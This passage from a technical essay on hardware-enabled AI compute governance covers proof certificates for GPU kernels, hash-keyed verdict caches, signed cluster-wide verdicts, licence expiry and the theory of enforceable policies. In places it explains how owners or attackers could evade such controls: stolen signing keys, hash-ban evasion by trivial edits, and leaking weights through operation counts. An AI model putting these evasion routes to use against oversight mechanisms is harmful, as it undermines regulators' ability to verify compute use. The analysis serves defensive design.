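| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 |

The tests ran on a server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. The time depended on the number of layers and GPUs, but hardly at all on the size of the matrices. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three training systems, and TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. One class of bug is the missing exchange in the example above. Such bugs are hard to find by testing because splitting the work changes the rounding, so even a correct run differs slightly from the reference.

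TrainVerify does not check the GPU kernels, the communication software or the rounding, and it takes the single-device model as correct by definition. It also produces no certificate, so a loader that did not trust whoever ran it would have to repeat up to nine hours of work on a large server, and would have to trust Z3. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) names three other systems, Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, which compare computation graphs differently, by searching for a sequence of algebraic rewriting steps that turns one graph into the other. A list of these steps would be a natural certificate, since a small program could check each one.

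LARK and TrainVerify could in principle be combined. TrainVerify assumes that operations such as matrix multiplication are implemented correctly, and LARK proves this for a particular GPU kernel. Both use exact arithmetic. Together, their proofs could connect a short, readable description of a model to the code running on thousands of accelerators. This would still require proofs about the communication software and the host program that launches the kernels. Each kernel would also have to match the data sizes in the plan, because LARK's preconditions fix those sizes.

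### The cost compared with a training run

Lu and colleagues say that training Llama 3 cost about $100 million and used up to 16,000 H100s for about three months, while training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million and used 2,000 GPUs for about two months. These figures imply plausible rates of roughly $3 and $2 per GPU-hour. The next table compares these training costs with the costs of verification. It assumes 1,000 different GPU kernels, $70 to find each proof, 11 minutes to check each certificate at $1 an hour, and nine hours for TrainVerify on a server that costs $20 an hour.

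| Item | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 1,000 proofs | $70,000 (0.07%) | $70,000 (1.2%) |
| Checking 1,000 certificates | $180 (0.0002%) | $180 (0.003%) |
| Verifying the execution plan | $180 (0.0002%) | $180 (0.003%) |
| Keeping the cluster idle while 64 cores check the certificates | $130,000 (0.13%) | $12,000 (0.2%) |

Checking takes negligible processor time, but an idle cluster is expensive. Llama 3's cluster cost about $46,000 an hour, so three hours of waiting would cost more than finding all the proofs. Checking on a single core while the cluster waited would take 180 hours, adding 8% to the Llama 3 run and 13% to the DeepSeek-V3 run, far above the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne allow in typical scenarios. Submitting the certificates in advance would again avoid the wait.

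The estimate for finding proofs is much less certain, mainly because of the number of GPU kernels. At $200 each, proofs for 5,000 kernels would cost $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the Llama 3 run and 17% of the cost of the DeepSeek-V3 run. The estimate also assumes that agents can find every proof, and LARK rejects the asynchronous GPU kernels that large training runs use. Both training runs date from 2024. For a run that cost ten times as much as Llama 3, 1,000 proofs would come to 0.007% of the run's cost.

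The cost of finding proofs depends on the number of new GPU kernels, not on how long they run, so it tends to take up a larger share of the budget in small jobs. At $70 each, 1,000 proofs cost $70,000, which is less than 1% of the budget only for runs that cost more than $7 million. For a $10,000 experiment with 50 new GPU kernels, the proofs would cost $3,500, about a third of the budget. They would cost nothing if the experiment used only GPU kernels that someone else had already proved safe.

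## Reusing a verdict without checking again

A loader can rely on an earlier check only if it keeps a record of the result that nobody else can alter. This record, the verdict cache, holds a short identifier for each accepted program, so the loader can recognise the program later and skip the proof checker.

### How the loader looks up a program

The identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from the program's bytes. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the program gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two programs with the same one. When a program arrives, the loader takes these steps:

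1. It copies the program into protected memory and computes the hash.
2. It looks for the hash in the verdict cache.
3. If the hash is there, it makes the program executable.
4. If not, it runs the proof checker on the certificate. If the certificate passes, it stores the hash and makes the program executable.

The loader would check the filling kernel's six-step proof once. On every later load, it would find the kernel's stored hash and skip the check. The *i* + 1 version has a different hash, so the lookup fails and the loader passes the certificate to the proof checker, which rejects it.

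The hash doesn't need to cover the certificate, because any valid proof is enough. On a cache hit, the loader doesn't need to receive the certificate. Someone should still keep it, because a bug in the proof checker could require checking everything again.

Hashing a 100-kilobyte GPU kernel takes 100 microseconds, assuming a speed of one gigabyte a second. Checking 200 small certificates like those in Linux would take 2.5 milliseconds, 25 times as long. Re-checking a LARK certificate would take 11 minutes, more than six million times as long as hashing the kernel.

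### Caches in existing GPU software

GPU software already stores compiled programs because compiling them is slow. In *How to save torch.compile so we don't need to re-compile*, a PyTorch user reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took over 15 minutes to compile every time it ran. The table compares several caches, based on NVIDIA's *CUDA Pro Tip*, PyTorch's *Compile Time Caching Configuration*, JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, AWS Neuron's *Compilation Cache* and the Linux kernel's *fs-verity* documentation. JAX is a numerical library that uses the compiler XLA, and Neuron is the software for Amazon's own AI chips.

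| System | What it stores | What prevents reuse |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA driver | Machine code compiled from PTX | A driver upgrade, or a full cache |
| PyTorch | Compiled graphs of operations | A change in the graph, input shapes or configuration |
| JAX | Compiled programs | A change in the computation, library version, compiler flags, GPU name or number of devices |
| AWS Neuron | Compiled graphs | A change in the graph, input description, versions, compiler settings or target chip |
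| Linux fs-verity | A tree of hashes for one file | Any change to the file's contents |

The four compiler caches save time but offer little protection against an attacker. By default, NVIDIA's driver stores compiled code in the user's home directory on Linux, and PyTorch uses the system's temporary directory. Anyone who can write to either directory could probably replace a stored program. JAX can compare a stored program with a freshly compiled one, but its *Configuration Options* lists this check as off by default.

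Linux's fs-verity is closer to what a loader needs. It divides a file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then builds a tree by hashing those hashes in groups of 128 until only one remains. After that, Linux can return the file's overall hash in constant time. It also checks each block against the tree when reading it from disk, so a compromised disk cannot swap the contents unnoticed. A loader could use such a tree for a large library and hash only the GPU kernels that a job needs.

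On its own, fs-verity shows only that a file has not changed, so Linux needs another mechanism to decide whether the file is approved. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), for example, can require a valid signature on each file. But the machine's administrator can add trusted certificates to the list that fs-verity uses for its built-in signatures. An accelerator that has to enforce rules against its owner must therefore keep its verdict cache out of the administrator's reach.

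### What the cache key must contain

The cache key is the string that the loader looks up. It must reflect more than a hash of the program, because the verdict also depends on the policy, the proof checker, the hardware and the launch settings.

| Part of the key | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact binary | If the key were the GPU kernel's name, an attacker could give the *i* + 1 version the filling kernel's name and inherit its verdict. |
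| Policy version | Suppose a filling kernel ignores *n* and always writes 131,072 bytes. It can pass a rule like Honeycomb's, which allows writes anywhere in the application's memory. After a switch to the stricter buffer rule, the old verdict would still let it run. |
| Checker version | A forged certificate that passed the buggy Linux checker would keep its verdict after Keel replaced that checker. |
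| Hardware model and driver | Suppose each group of threads has a row of 32 cells, and each thread writes to the cell that matches its place in the group. On a GPU with groups of 64, half of the threads would write past the end of the row. |
| Launch settings | A proof for *n* = 500 does not cover a launch with *n* = 900, which would overrun an 800-element buffer. |

The group sizes in the hardware example are the ones Zhang and colleagues use, 32 threads for NVIDIA's GPUs and 64 for AMD's. They had to make the size adjustable when they extended LARK to AMD. The exact binary usually differs between hardware models too, but a proof also depends on a description of what each instruction does. LARK identifies its instruction tables by their hashes, and a verdict's key could include those hashes.

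A machine may also contain more than one model of GPU. According to *On-disk Kernel Caching*, the Python compiler Numba stores a separate compiled version of a program for each GPU generation and picks the one that matches the GPU where the program first launches. A loader should instead look up the verdict for the GPU that is about to run the program.

PyTorch's *How To Bring Compile Time Down to Zero* says that a cache key must capture the compiler's source code, the GPU's capabilities and the source of Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, because any of these can change without a new version number. The key for a stored verdict avoids this problem if it includes hashes of the proof checker and the policy instead of their version numbers.

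Developers of compiler caches sometimes leave relevant settings out of the cache key. JackCaoG reports in *Persistent Cache will not recompile when XLA_IR_DEBUG and XLA_HLO_DEBUG changed* that a PyTorch cache kept returning the old program after the user had changed the debugging settings. The user only got a program with the wrong debugging information, but a similar omission in a verdict cache could let an unproved program run.

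Including too much in the key is safer than including too little. Some JAX programs contain the memory address of a helper function, which changes from run to run. The key changes with it, so JAX never finds the stored program. In a verdict cache, this would waste time on repeated checks, but it would not make the loader accept an unsafe program.

The cache key doesn't always need to include launch settings. The filling kernel's proof covers every *n* up to *m*, so the cache can store one entry with the precondition *n* ≤ *m*, which the loader tests at each launch. If a proof covers only one size, each size needs its own entry.

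### What remains to be done at each launch

Hashing a GPU kernel at every launch could take longer than running it. The loader can instead give each accepted kernel a number, called a handle, when it locks the code in memory. Each launch request then includes the handle, and the loader looks it up in a small table. The handle must expire when the code is unlocked, because the code could then change between the check and its use.

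The loader also has to test the preconditions. LARK's theorems assume the following:

- Each buffer starts at an address that is a multiple of its element size, or of the size of a group of elements that the GPU loads together.
- No two buffers overlap.
- If a matrix can have gaps between its rows, the distance from the start of one row to the next is at least the length of a row. If rows of 512 elements started 500 elements apart, the last 12 elements of each row would share memory with the next row.
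- The matrix sizes and the number of threads in each block match the ones in the theorem. For some GPU kernels the number of blocks must match too.

The buffer policy also requires every buffer to fit inside the memory the host has allocated for it. In the filling example, this is the test *n* ≤ *m*.

Preconditions can move work from the GPU kernel to the loader. One normalisation kernel in vLLM checks at run time whether its data is aligned and chooses a code path to suit. Zhang and colleagues removed that check before proving the kernel safe and kept only the path for aligned data, so something outside the kernel has to ensure alignment. Preconditions can also rule out harmless launches. For example, multiplying a matrix by itself passes the same buffer twice, which breaks the rule against overlapping buffers even though the kernel only reads that buffer.

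For a multiplication of two matrices stored without gaps, the loader needs about 24 comparisons:

- 3 for the alignment of the three buffers
- 6 for whether each buffer starts and ends inside its allocation
- 6 for overlaps between the three pairs of buffers
- 3 for the matrix sizes
- 6 for the numbers of threads and blocks in each of three directions

The tests take about a nanosecond each, or 24 nanoseconds in total. The loader also needs four table lookups, one for the handle and three for the allocations. Each takes about 5 nanoseconds if the lookup data is in the processor's fast memory and about 100 if it is in main memory. The total is therefore roughly 50 to 400 nanoseconds. These figures are estimates. The table compares them with the ten microseconds that El-Hadedy measured for a gate that verifies a cryptographic seal at every start. It assumes that the accelerator waits for the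 tests.

| Time the GPU kernel runs | Tests take 50 nanoseconds | Tests take 400 nanoseconds | Tests take 10 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 microseconds | 2.5% | 20% | 500% |
| 11 microseconds | 0.5% | 3.6% | 91% |
| 370 microseconds | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The tests add almost no overhead to large matrix multiplications unless each launch needs cryptography. For very short GPU kernels, even the fast tests could use up the 1–2% overhead that Petrie and Aarne allow in typical scenarios. The loader can avoid most of this delay by testing requests while they wait in the queue, as long as nobody can edit them afterwards.

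### One verdict per GPU kernel, per binary or per job

A verdict can cover a single GPU kernel, a binary file that contains many of them, or a whole job.

| Unit | Advantage | What forces a new check |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | Different jobs can share the verdict | A change to that GPU kernel |
| Binary | One lookup covers a whole library | A change to any GPU kernel in the file |
| Job | Covers the order of launches and the communication between accelerators | A change to any GPU kernel, data size or step |

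Checking whole binaries can waste a lot of time. NVIDIA's *Pascal Compatibility Guide* describes a similar problem in compilation. When GPU kernels lack machine code for the GPU in use, the driver compiles all of them from every linked library, including kernels that the program never launches. Suppose a library holds 1,000 GPU kernels, a job uses 50 of them, and each check takes 11 minutes. On one processor core, checking the whole library takes 183 hours, while checking the 50 takes about 9. If the library's developer then fixes one kernel, rechecking takes another 183 hours with one verdict per binary, but only 11 minutes with one per kernel. A tree of hashes like the one in fs-verity could allow a single lookup for an unchanged library and new checks only for the parts that changed.

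A job's proof can build on the verdicts for its GPU kernels without repeating their proofs. Suppose a job runs one kernel that sets the first *n* elements of an *m*-element buffer to *v*, then another that doubles them. Each kernel has a theorem stating that it does this correctly if *n* ≤ *m*. The job's proof uses only these two theorems to conclude that, under the same condition, the elements end up as 2*v*. If the host allocates 800 elements and always passes *n* = 800, the job's proof can also establish *n* ≤ *m* for both launches in advance.

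If the developer replaces the doubling kernel with a faster one that satisfies the same theorem, the job's proof still holds. For a job with 1,000 GPU kernels and a nine-hour check of its execution plan, checking one replacement kernel would take 11 minutes, compared with 192 hours for rechecking the whole job.

Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar to a verdict per job. The developer would describe the whole computation beforehand, and the secure processor would analyse the description and then confirm that the accelerators follow it. At each launch, the loader could compare the request with the next entry in the plan instead of looking up the allocations. This works only if the developer can predict every step. For example, the routing in a mixture-of-experts model depends on the data, so a fixed description can't cover it. Such a job would still need verdicts for individual GPU kernels,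 with precondition tests at launch.

### New shapes and newly compiled code

Many misses come from just-in-time compilation, which compiles a GPU kernel only when a job needs it. PyTorch reuses a compiled graph only if the input shapes are the same, so a new shape can produce a new binary with a new hash. An example log in JAX's debugging guide shows a compilation that took about 10 seconds. Adding 2.5 milliseconds of proof checking would hardly matter, but adding an 11-minute check would make the delay 67 times as long.

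The new binary also needs a certificate. If agents have to search for a proof each time, as in LARK, a new shape could stop the job for hours. To avoid this, the compiler would have to generate the certificate itself, or the developer would need a GPU kernel with one proof for all sizes.

There seem to be few published counts of how often real training jobs recompile, so the figures below are only illustrative. Suppose a job trains on texts of 1 to 4,096 tokens, and 50 of its GPU kernels depend on text length.

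| How the job handles lengths | Cache entries | Checking time at 11 minutes each, one core |
|---|---|---|
| A separate proof for every length | 204,800 | 4.3 years |
| Lengths rounded up to a multiple of 256 | 800 | 6 days |
| One proof for all lengths | 50 | 9 hours |

If all lengths are equally common, rounding up adds about 128 tokens to an average text of 2,048, or 6% more work. This is more than Petrie and Aarne's 5% for safety measures that regulation requires. Developers of large language models usually avoid this extra work by joining texts end to end and cutting them into pieces of one fixed length.

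A driver upgrade causes many misses at once. RAPIDS's *Advanced Topics* explains that compiled GPU kernels in NVIDIA's on-disk cache remain valid until the next driver upgrade. The new driver may then produce different machine code from the same PTX. If the certificates are about machine code, the developer may need new checks and new proofs, and the proofs cost roughly $70 each. To avoid this, the developer can keep the machine code that already has a certificate. Users can't control how the driver caches the code it compiles, but NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* let a program compile PTX itself and store the result.

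A full cache can also cause misses. NVIDIA's post describes a library whose compiled code exceeded the CUDA cache's limit, which was then 32 megabytes, so the driver spent 75 seconds recompiling it at every start. A verdict cache is much less likely to fill up, because 10,000 GPU kernels would need only 2 megabytes if each entry took 200 bytes.

### One machine checks for the whole cluster

GPU software already shares compiled programs between machines. When several JAX processes start with an empty cache, all of them compile, but only one writes the result to the shared disk for later runs. SGLang's *Enabling cache for torch.compile* recommends compiling a model once and copying the cache to the other machines. A cluster could share verdicts in the same way, with a signature to protect them:

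1. A checking machine runs the proof checker on each certificate.
2. For each accepted program, it writes a record with the cache key, the preconditions and an expiry date.
3. It signs the list of records with a secret key.
4. Each accelerator verifies the signature with the matching public key and copies the records into its own verdict cache.

Checking 1,000 LARK certificates once costs about $180, as estimated earlier. If a processor for each of 100,000 accelerators repeated the checks, they would take 18 million core-hours and cost $18 million. A 90-day run on this cluster would cost $648 million at $3 an hour per accelerator, so the repeated checks would add 2.8%. If the accelerators also waited for the checks to finish, the job would start more than a week late.

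Sharing verdicts saves much less money when the certificates are small. If each accelerator needed 11 seconds to check all 1,000 GPU kernels, the cluster would use about 306 core-hours, or $306. Checking locally would be worth the money, because nobody would have to trust a separate checking machine. But a small secure processor could hardly re-check LARK's certificates, so an accelerator that used them would probably have to accept someone else's verdict.

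A shared verdict adds the signing key and the checking machine to the trusted base. Someone who stole the key could make all 100,000 accelerators accept an unsafe program, whereas with local checks an attacker has to defeat each accelerator separately. The accelerators also rely on the checking machine having run the proof checker. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that a measurement of the software in a machine's memory doesn't show that the software ran.

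Several independent machines could check the same certificates, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge a verdict. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar rule for updates to an accelerator's secure processor. The processor computes the update's hash, ignores signatures from unknown or repeated signers, and accepts the update once *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. If five parties each checked all 1,000 certificates and the accelerators required three signatures, the checking would cost about $900 in total.

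Random re-checks would be another safeguard. If a server near each of the 100,000 accelerators re-checked one random certificate, the servers would check each certificate about 100 times and almost certainly find any false verdict that the whole cluster relied on. This would cost about $18,000, or 0.003% of the run. It would be much weaker against a forged verdict sent to a single accelerator, because the server re-checking for that accelerator would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the affected certificate.

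The signed record should also name the policy. With Linux's built-in fs-verity signatures, any trusted key can sign any file. If verdicts worked this way, someone with a key meant for a loose test policy could approve programs to run on production accelerators.

### Withdrawing a verdict

If the cache key contains the policy version, old verdicts no longer match once the policy changes. The system needs a rule for who may change the policy, because an attacker who could loosen it would not need to forge proofs. Petrie and Aarne's rule of *k* signatures out of *n* could apply here. They suggest that a small change to a setting might need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system, and that an update could change the rules for approving later updates.

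The accelerator's owner could refuse to install a stricter policy. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that accelerators should need a new licence periodically, and that each licence should state the oldest version still allowed. An accelerator would stop if its licence ran out or its version was too old. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new policy for up to three months. Shorter licences would bring new policies into use sooner but give operators more work. The accelerator would also have to reject old lists of signed verdicts, for example by keeping the latest list's version number in secure memory.

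A policy change doesn't have to interrupt training. The checking machine can test the stored certificates against the new policy before the policy takes effect, and the developer can replace any GPU kernels that fail. Switching to a looser policy takes even less work. Every program that stays inside its own buffers also stays inside the application's memory, so one proof of this would let the machine reuse all the verdicts from the buffer rule under a looser rule like Honeycomb's.

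A regulator might also want to ban one program that obeys the policy but turns out to be harmful. The loader would need to check a list of banned hashes first, because if the regulator only deleted the verdict, the loader would check the certificate again and accept the program. An attacker could easily evade the ban by changing an instruction that has no effect on safety, which gives the program a new hash, and submitting the new version with a valid certificate. Stopping every version would require a stricter policy.

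If the proof checker turns out to have a bug, the cluster may need to check everything again. Checking 1,000 LARK certificates takes about three hours on 64 cores. The re-check costs little, but stopping 100,000 accelerators while it runs would cost about $860,000. The operator could let the job continue during the re-check, but an unsafe program might then run for another three hours.

If a bug affects a known rule or instruction, only the proofs that depend on it need a re-check. For example, if LARK's developers had not found their wrong definition of the 2^*x* instruction until after issuing certificates, they would have needed to re-check only proofs about GPU kernels that use it. If 30 of the 1,000 kernels did, the re-check would take 5.5 core-hours. A memory error in the proof checker, like the two in the older Linux checker, would require re-checking every verdict, because a malicious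 certificate might have changed any result.

Replacing the proof checker also doesn't undo what a wrongly accepted program has already done. The program could have written to memory outside its buffers, including the verdict cache if that was within reach. After a serious bug, restarting each accelerator with an empty cache and filling it from newly signed verdicts is therefore safer than deleting suspicious entries one by one.

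## Which properties have to be watched while the program runs

A stored verdict helps only with rules that a proof can settle before the program runs. Rules about memory are usually of this kind. But no proof about the code can establish whether a permit will have expired by next week, or how much computation went into the model that a job starts from. Computer security researchers have worked out which rules each enforcement method can handle, and watching a program is more powerful than analysing its code for some rules and less powerful for others.

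### Safety and liveness

A run of a program is a sequence of steps, which may go on forever. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, set out the standard division of rules about single runs:

- A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and no later step can repair the damage.
- A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Whatever a run has done so far, it could still go on to satisfy the property.

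"No thread writes outside its buffer" is a safety property. "The GPU kernel eventually finishes" is a liveness property, because a kernel that has run for an hour might still finish in the next second. Every rule about single runs combines a safety part with a liveness part. For example, "the GPU kernel fills the buffer with *v*" means that the kernel never finishes with the wrong contents in the buffer (safety) and that it does finish (liveness). A safety policy, meaning any rule that a loader enforces, can include both.

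A deadline turns a liveness property, such as termination, into a safety property. If a GPU kernel must finish within a million steps, a run that reaches step 1,000,001 has broken the rule. Zhang and colleagues use this in LARK, where each proof comes with a limit on how many steps a thread may take before the next point where threads synchronise. In LARK's model of the GPU, running out of steps is an error, so a LARK certificate also proves that the kernel stops.

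### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor with access only to the steps taken so far can enforce only safety properties. Three requirements rule out all other properties. The monitor must judge each run without information about other runs. It must stop any run that has broken the rule, even if later steps would correct the violation, because the program might halt before reaching them. It must also act after a finite number of steps.

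Schneider describes monitors as simple machines with a few states. Schneider's machine for the rule that a program may not send data after reading a file has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the machine to the second state, where the monitor stops the program if it tries to send anything. This takes one bit of memory, however long the program runs. But the rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that a system may have many, some of them buried deep inside it.

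There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If no delivery comes, the monitor would have to block the fourth tick, which it can only observe.

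A monitor on an accelerator can enforce "no launch starts after the permit expires" because it controls launches. It doesn't control whether the operator submits the training log within a day of the end of the run, so it can't enforce that deadline and can only block further launches once the operator has missed it.

### Analysing, watching or rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two methods that act before the program runs. Static analysis examines the program and accepts or rejects it in finite time. Program rewriting changes the program so that it cannot break the rule being enforced.

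One of their examples is a rule that no program may write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. No static analysis can correctly decide, for every program, whether it obeys this rule. A monitor can enforce the rule without deciding that in advance, by stepping in when the program is about to write to one of those cells. A monitor could also run any static analysis at the program's first step, so for rules about single runs, monitors can enforce everything that static analysis can, and more.

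Static analysis still has practical advantages. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds a possible violation before the program does any work. If a monitor stops a training run on day 80 of 90, the developer may have to undo part of the computation, and by then the cluster has used most of its budget.

A rewriter must produce a program that always obeys the rule and, if the original already obeyed it, behaves equivalently to the original. Honeycomb meets both conditions when it inserts address tests into a GPU kernel, since the tests don't change the behavior of a program that stays inside its memory.

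Rewriting can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, so every program has to behave exactly as if the file were not there. Hamlen and colleagues suggest rewriting each program so that its directory listings leave the file out. This prevents any program from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behavior of programs that would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't have to work out which kind it was given. A monitor could try to run a second copy of the program without the file and compare the two, but two copies can behave equivalently without keeping in step, so the monitor might wait forever for one to catch up.

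### Rules that no single run can break

The secret-file rule is hard to monitor because it compares what a program does with what it would have done in other circumstances. Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties. They describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it obeys the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit breaks this rule, but nobody could tell it from the first system by watching one run, because each of its runs is also a possible run of the first.

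An accelerator could have the same problem if it had to report its work to a regulator without revealing anything about a model's weights. Suppose one program reports the number of operations it performed, and another adds 1 to that number if a certain weight is positive. When the monitor receives a report of 1,000,001, it can't tell whether that is the true count or a count of 1,000,000 with 1 added to reveal that the weight is positive.

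A proof method called self-composition can distinguish the honest program from the leaky one before either runs. It joins two copies of a program, each with its own variables. Both copies get the same public inputs but different weights, and the proof has to show that their reports are always equal. This works for the honest program because both reports follow the same formula, which contains only the sizes of the matrices. The proof fails for the leaky program because its reports differ when the weight is positive in one copy and negative in the other. Equality of the two reports is a safety property of the combined program, so an ordinary certificate can establish it.

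Clarkson and Schneider prove that self-composition works for any safety-like rule whose violations always show up in at most *k* runs, using *k* copies of the program. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend self-composition to a larger class of rules. No fixed number of copies is enough for every rule. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits secrets into any number of pieces and must never output all the pieces of any secret over all its runs. Someone who smuggled out a model's weights a little at a time over many jobs would break a similar rule.

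A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all reports once a program has read the weights, but that would stop the program that doesn't leak as well as the one that does.

### Rice's theorem and what a certificate changes

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. A similar argument applies to the buffer rule. Any program can be changed so that it works only in its own memory and, if it finishes, writes one element past the end of a buffer. The changed program breaks the buffer rule exactly when the original stops, so a procedure that could always decide whether a program breaks the rule could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

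Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much these limits matter for accelerators. The theorem is about all programs, with unlimited memory and time. A GPU kernel with a fixed amount of memory and a time limit has a finite number of possible runs. A checker could in principle try them all, but in practice there are too many. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers contains about 268 million bits, so it has about 2^268,000,000 possible contents. It helps that most GPU kernels are far simpler than the programs that make the theorem true. The filling kernel, for example, needed a proof of six steps.

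Hamlen and colleagues point out that some rules that are undecidable for code alone become decidable for code that comes with a proof. The loader only has to check whether that proof is valid, and this check always finishes.

Some safe programs still have no proof. If every safe program had one, anybody could decide the buffer rule by running two searches side by side. One would try every possible proof in order of length, and the other would run the program on every possible input for longer and longer, looking for a bad write. One of them would eventually succeed, which would again solve Turing's problem. A program that the loader rejects may therefore still be safe. The producer can usually get such a program accepted by adding a runtime test.

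A certificate cannot make up for missing information. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that lack computing power from mechanisms that cannot observe the relevant events. More computing power may help find a harder proof, but it doesn't reveal which data a job will receive or when it will run. Some rules also cannot yet be written down. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note that malicious intent is not a technical property a chip could observe, and that many safety properties of advanced AI systems are not yet defined precisely enough to check automatically.

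### When each rule can be settled

The table sorts rules by the earliest point at which enough information exists to settle them.

| Information needed | Example of a rule | Earliest point |
|---|---|---|
| The code | GPU kernels stay inside their buffers and have no data races | When the program is compiled |
| Code and launch settings | A fixed computation uses at most a given number of operations | When the developer fixes the sizes |
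| The data | Every training text comes from an approved collection | When the data arrive |
| Earlier jobs | The total computation behind a model stays under a limit | When the job loads its starting weights |
| The surroundings | The permit is valid, and the cluster has at most 1,000 accelerators | At each moment of the run |
| The hardware | No chip is faulty and nobody has opened its case | At each moment of the run |

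*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) uses the program verifier VerCors to check CUDA code against annotations, both written by a language model. A successful check proves what the annotations state, such as memory safety and the absence of data races, but it doesn't cover CUDA behaviour missing from VerCors's model or the annotations. Such properties also hold only under preconditions on the buffers and launch sizes, which the loader tests at each launch.

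**Launch settings.** Multiplying an *a* × *b* matrix by a *b* × *c* one takes about 2*abc* operations. A proof can establish this formula for all sizes, but the actual count depends on the sizes the host passes at launch. For the large Llama 3 multiplication in the break-even examples, the count is about 480 billion. If a job has a fixed list of launches, the loader can add up their operations before the first launch.

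Some properties depend on the data the program processes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which sub-networks process each token, so a proof about the code can't establish the route in advance. The operation count may still be predictable. If every token always goes to two of eight equally large sub-networks, the total is the same whichever two they are. For rules about where training data come from, the accelerator could record a hash of each piece of data, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, so that the developer could later show an auditor which data the job used. If the developer fixes the whole dataset in advance, the loader could check the hashes before training starts, but it couldn't do this for messages that users send during the run.

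**Earlier jobs.** Two jobs can have identical code and each perform 10^24 operations, even if one starts from random weights and the other from a model that has already taken 10^26 operations to train. Only a record of past work can distinguish them. Petrie and colleagues also describe how such records could support a negative claim, for example that a company has trained no model above some limit. The company would show that its known jobs and idle time account for the full capacity of its data centres, leaving none for a secret training run.

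Some rules depend on the accelerator's surroundings, which can change while the program runs. A cluster can gain machines after a job has started, and a permit can run out. Petrie and colleagues explain that a permit has to expire by itself because the owner controls what information reaches the accelerator. The owner could block a "stop" message, but blocking a renewal only makes the accelerator stop sooner. Rules about location also depend on the surroundings. If a trusted landmark receives a reply from an accelerator within 10 milliseconds of sending it a message, the accelerator is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

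The hardware has to be watched while the program runs because a certificate is a proof about a mathematical description of the chip, and it can't rule out a chip that doesn't match the description. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a secure processor could recompute a random part of each result. If it recomputed 1% of the entries in a matrix, it would have a 63% chance of catching an error that affected 100 entries, but only a 1% chance of catching an error in a single entry. The protection needed against tampering depends on the claim. A case that would show signs of having been opened is enough to support claims about past work, but a promise about future work requires a case that disables the accelerator before an attacker can get past the rules.

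A rule can need information from several rows. For example, "stop when the permit expires" depends on the clock, so the program has to read the clock during the run. A certificate checked at load time can prove that the program does this before each training step and stops if the date is too late.

### Declaring the computation in advance or as it happens

To check rules about a whole job, a secure processor needs to know which operations the job performs. Petrie and Aarne consider two ways for a developer to declare them. With a static declaration, the developer describes the whole job in advance, as mentioned in the previous section, and the secure processor checks this description against the rules before the job starts. With a dynamic declaration, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens. The secure processor confirms that the accelerator carries it out, logs it,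 and checks the log against the rules from time to time.

A static declaration can prevent a violation before the job uses any computing time. If the rule is a limit of 10^26 operations and the operations in the job's description add up to 10^27, the job never starts. With a dynamic declaration, the same job might run for weeks before it reached the limit and stopped.

Dynamic declarations can cover computations that depend on the data, such as the routing in a mixture-of-experts model. They also avoid the limits that Rice's theorem places on static checks. If a program contains "if the loss is above 2, do X, otherwise do Y", a static check has to allow for both branches and may have to reason about when each one occurs, while the log of a run contains only the branch the program took.

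The log can become very large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs 10 GPU kernels a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe. That makes a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators working on the same job, and 10 gigabytes a second for a million, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. At 5,500 launches a second, the rate in the earlier mixture-of-experts example, 100,000 accelerators would produce 550 gigabytes a second. Training repeats nearly the same step many times, so the software could probably store one description of the step and log only the differences. Petrie and Aarne expect that, for most rules, the accelerators would have to share the work of analysing the log.

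Either kind of declaration could be false. If the secure processor can rely on the accelerator to execute instructions correctly, it can work out the operation from the GPU kernel's code. Otherwise it can recompute random parts of the results. A certificate like LARK's would be a third option for the operations it covers, because it proves that a particular binary performs, for example, a matrix multiplication. The secure processor would then only have to check the binary's hash.

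### Counting the operations behind a model

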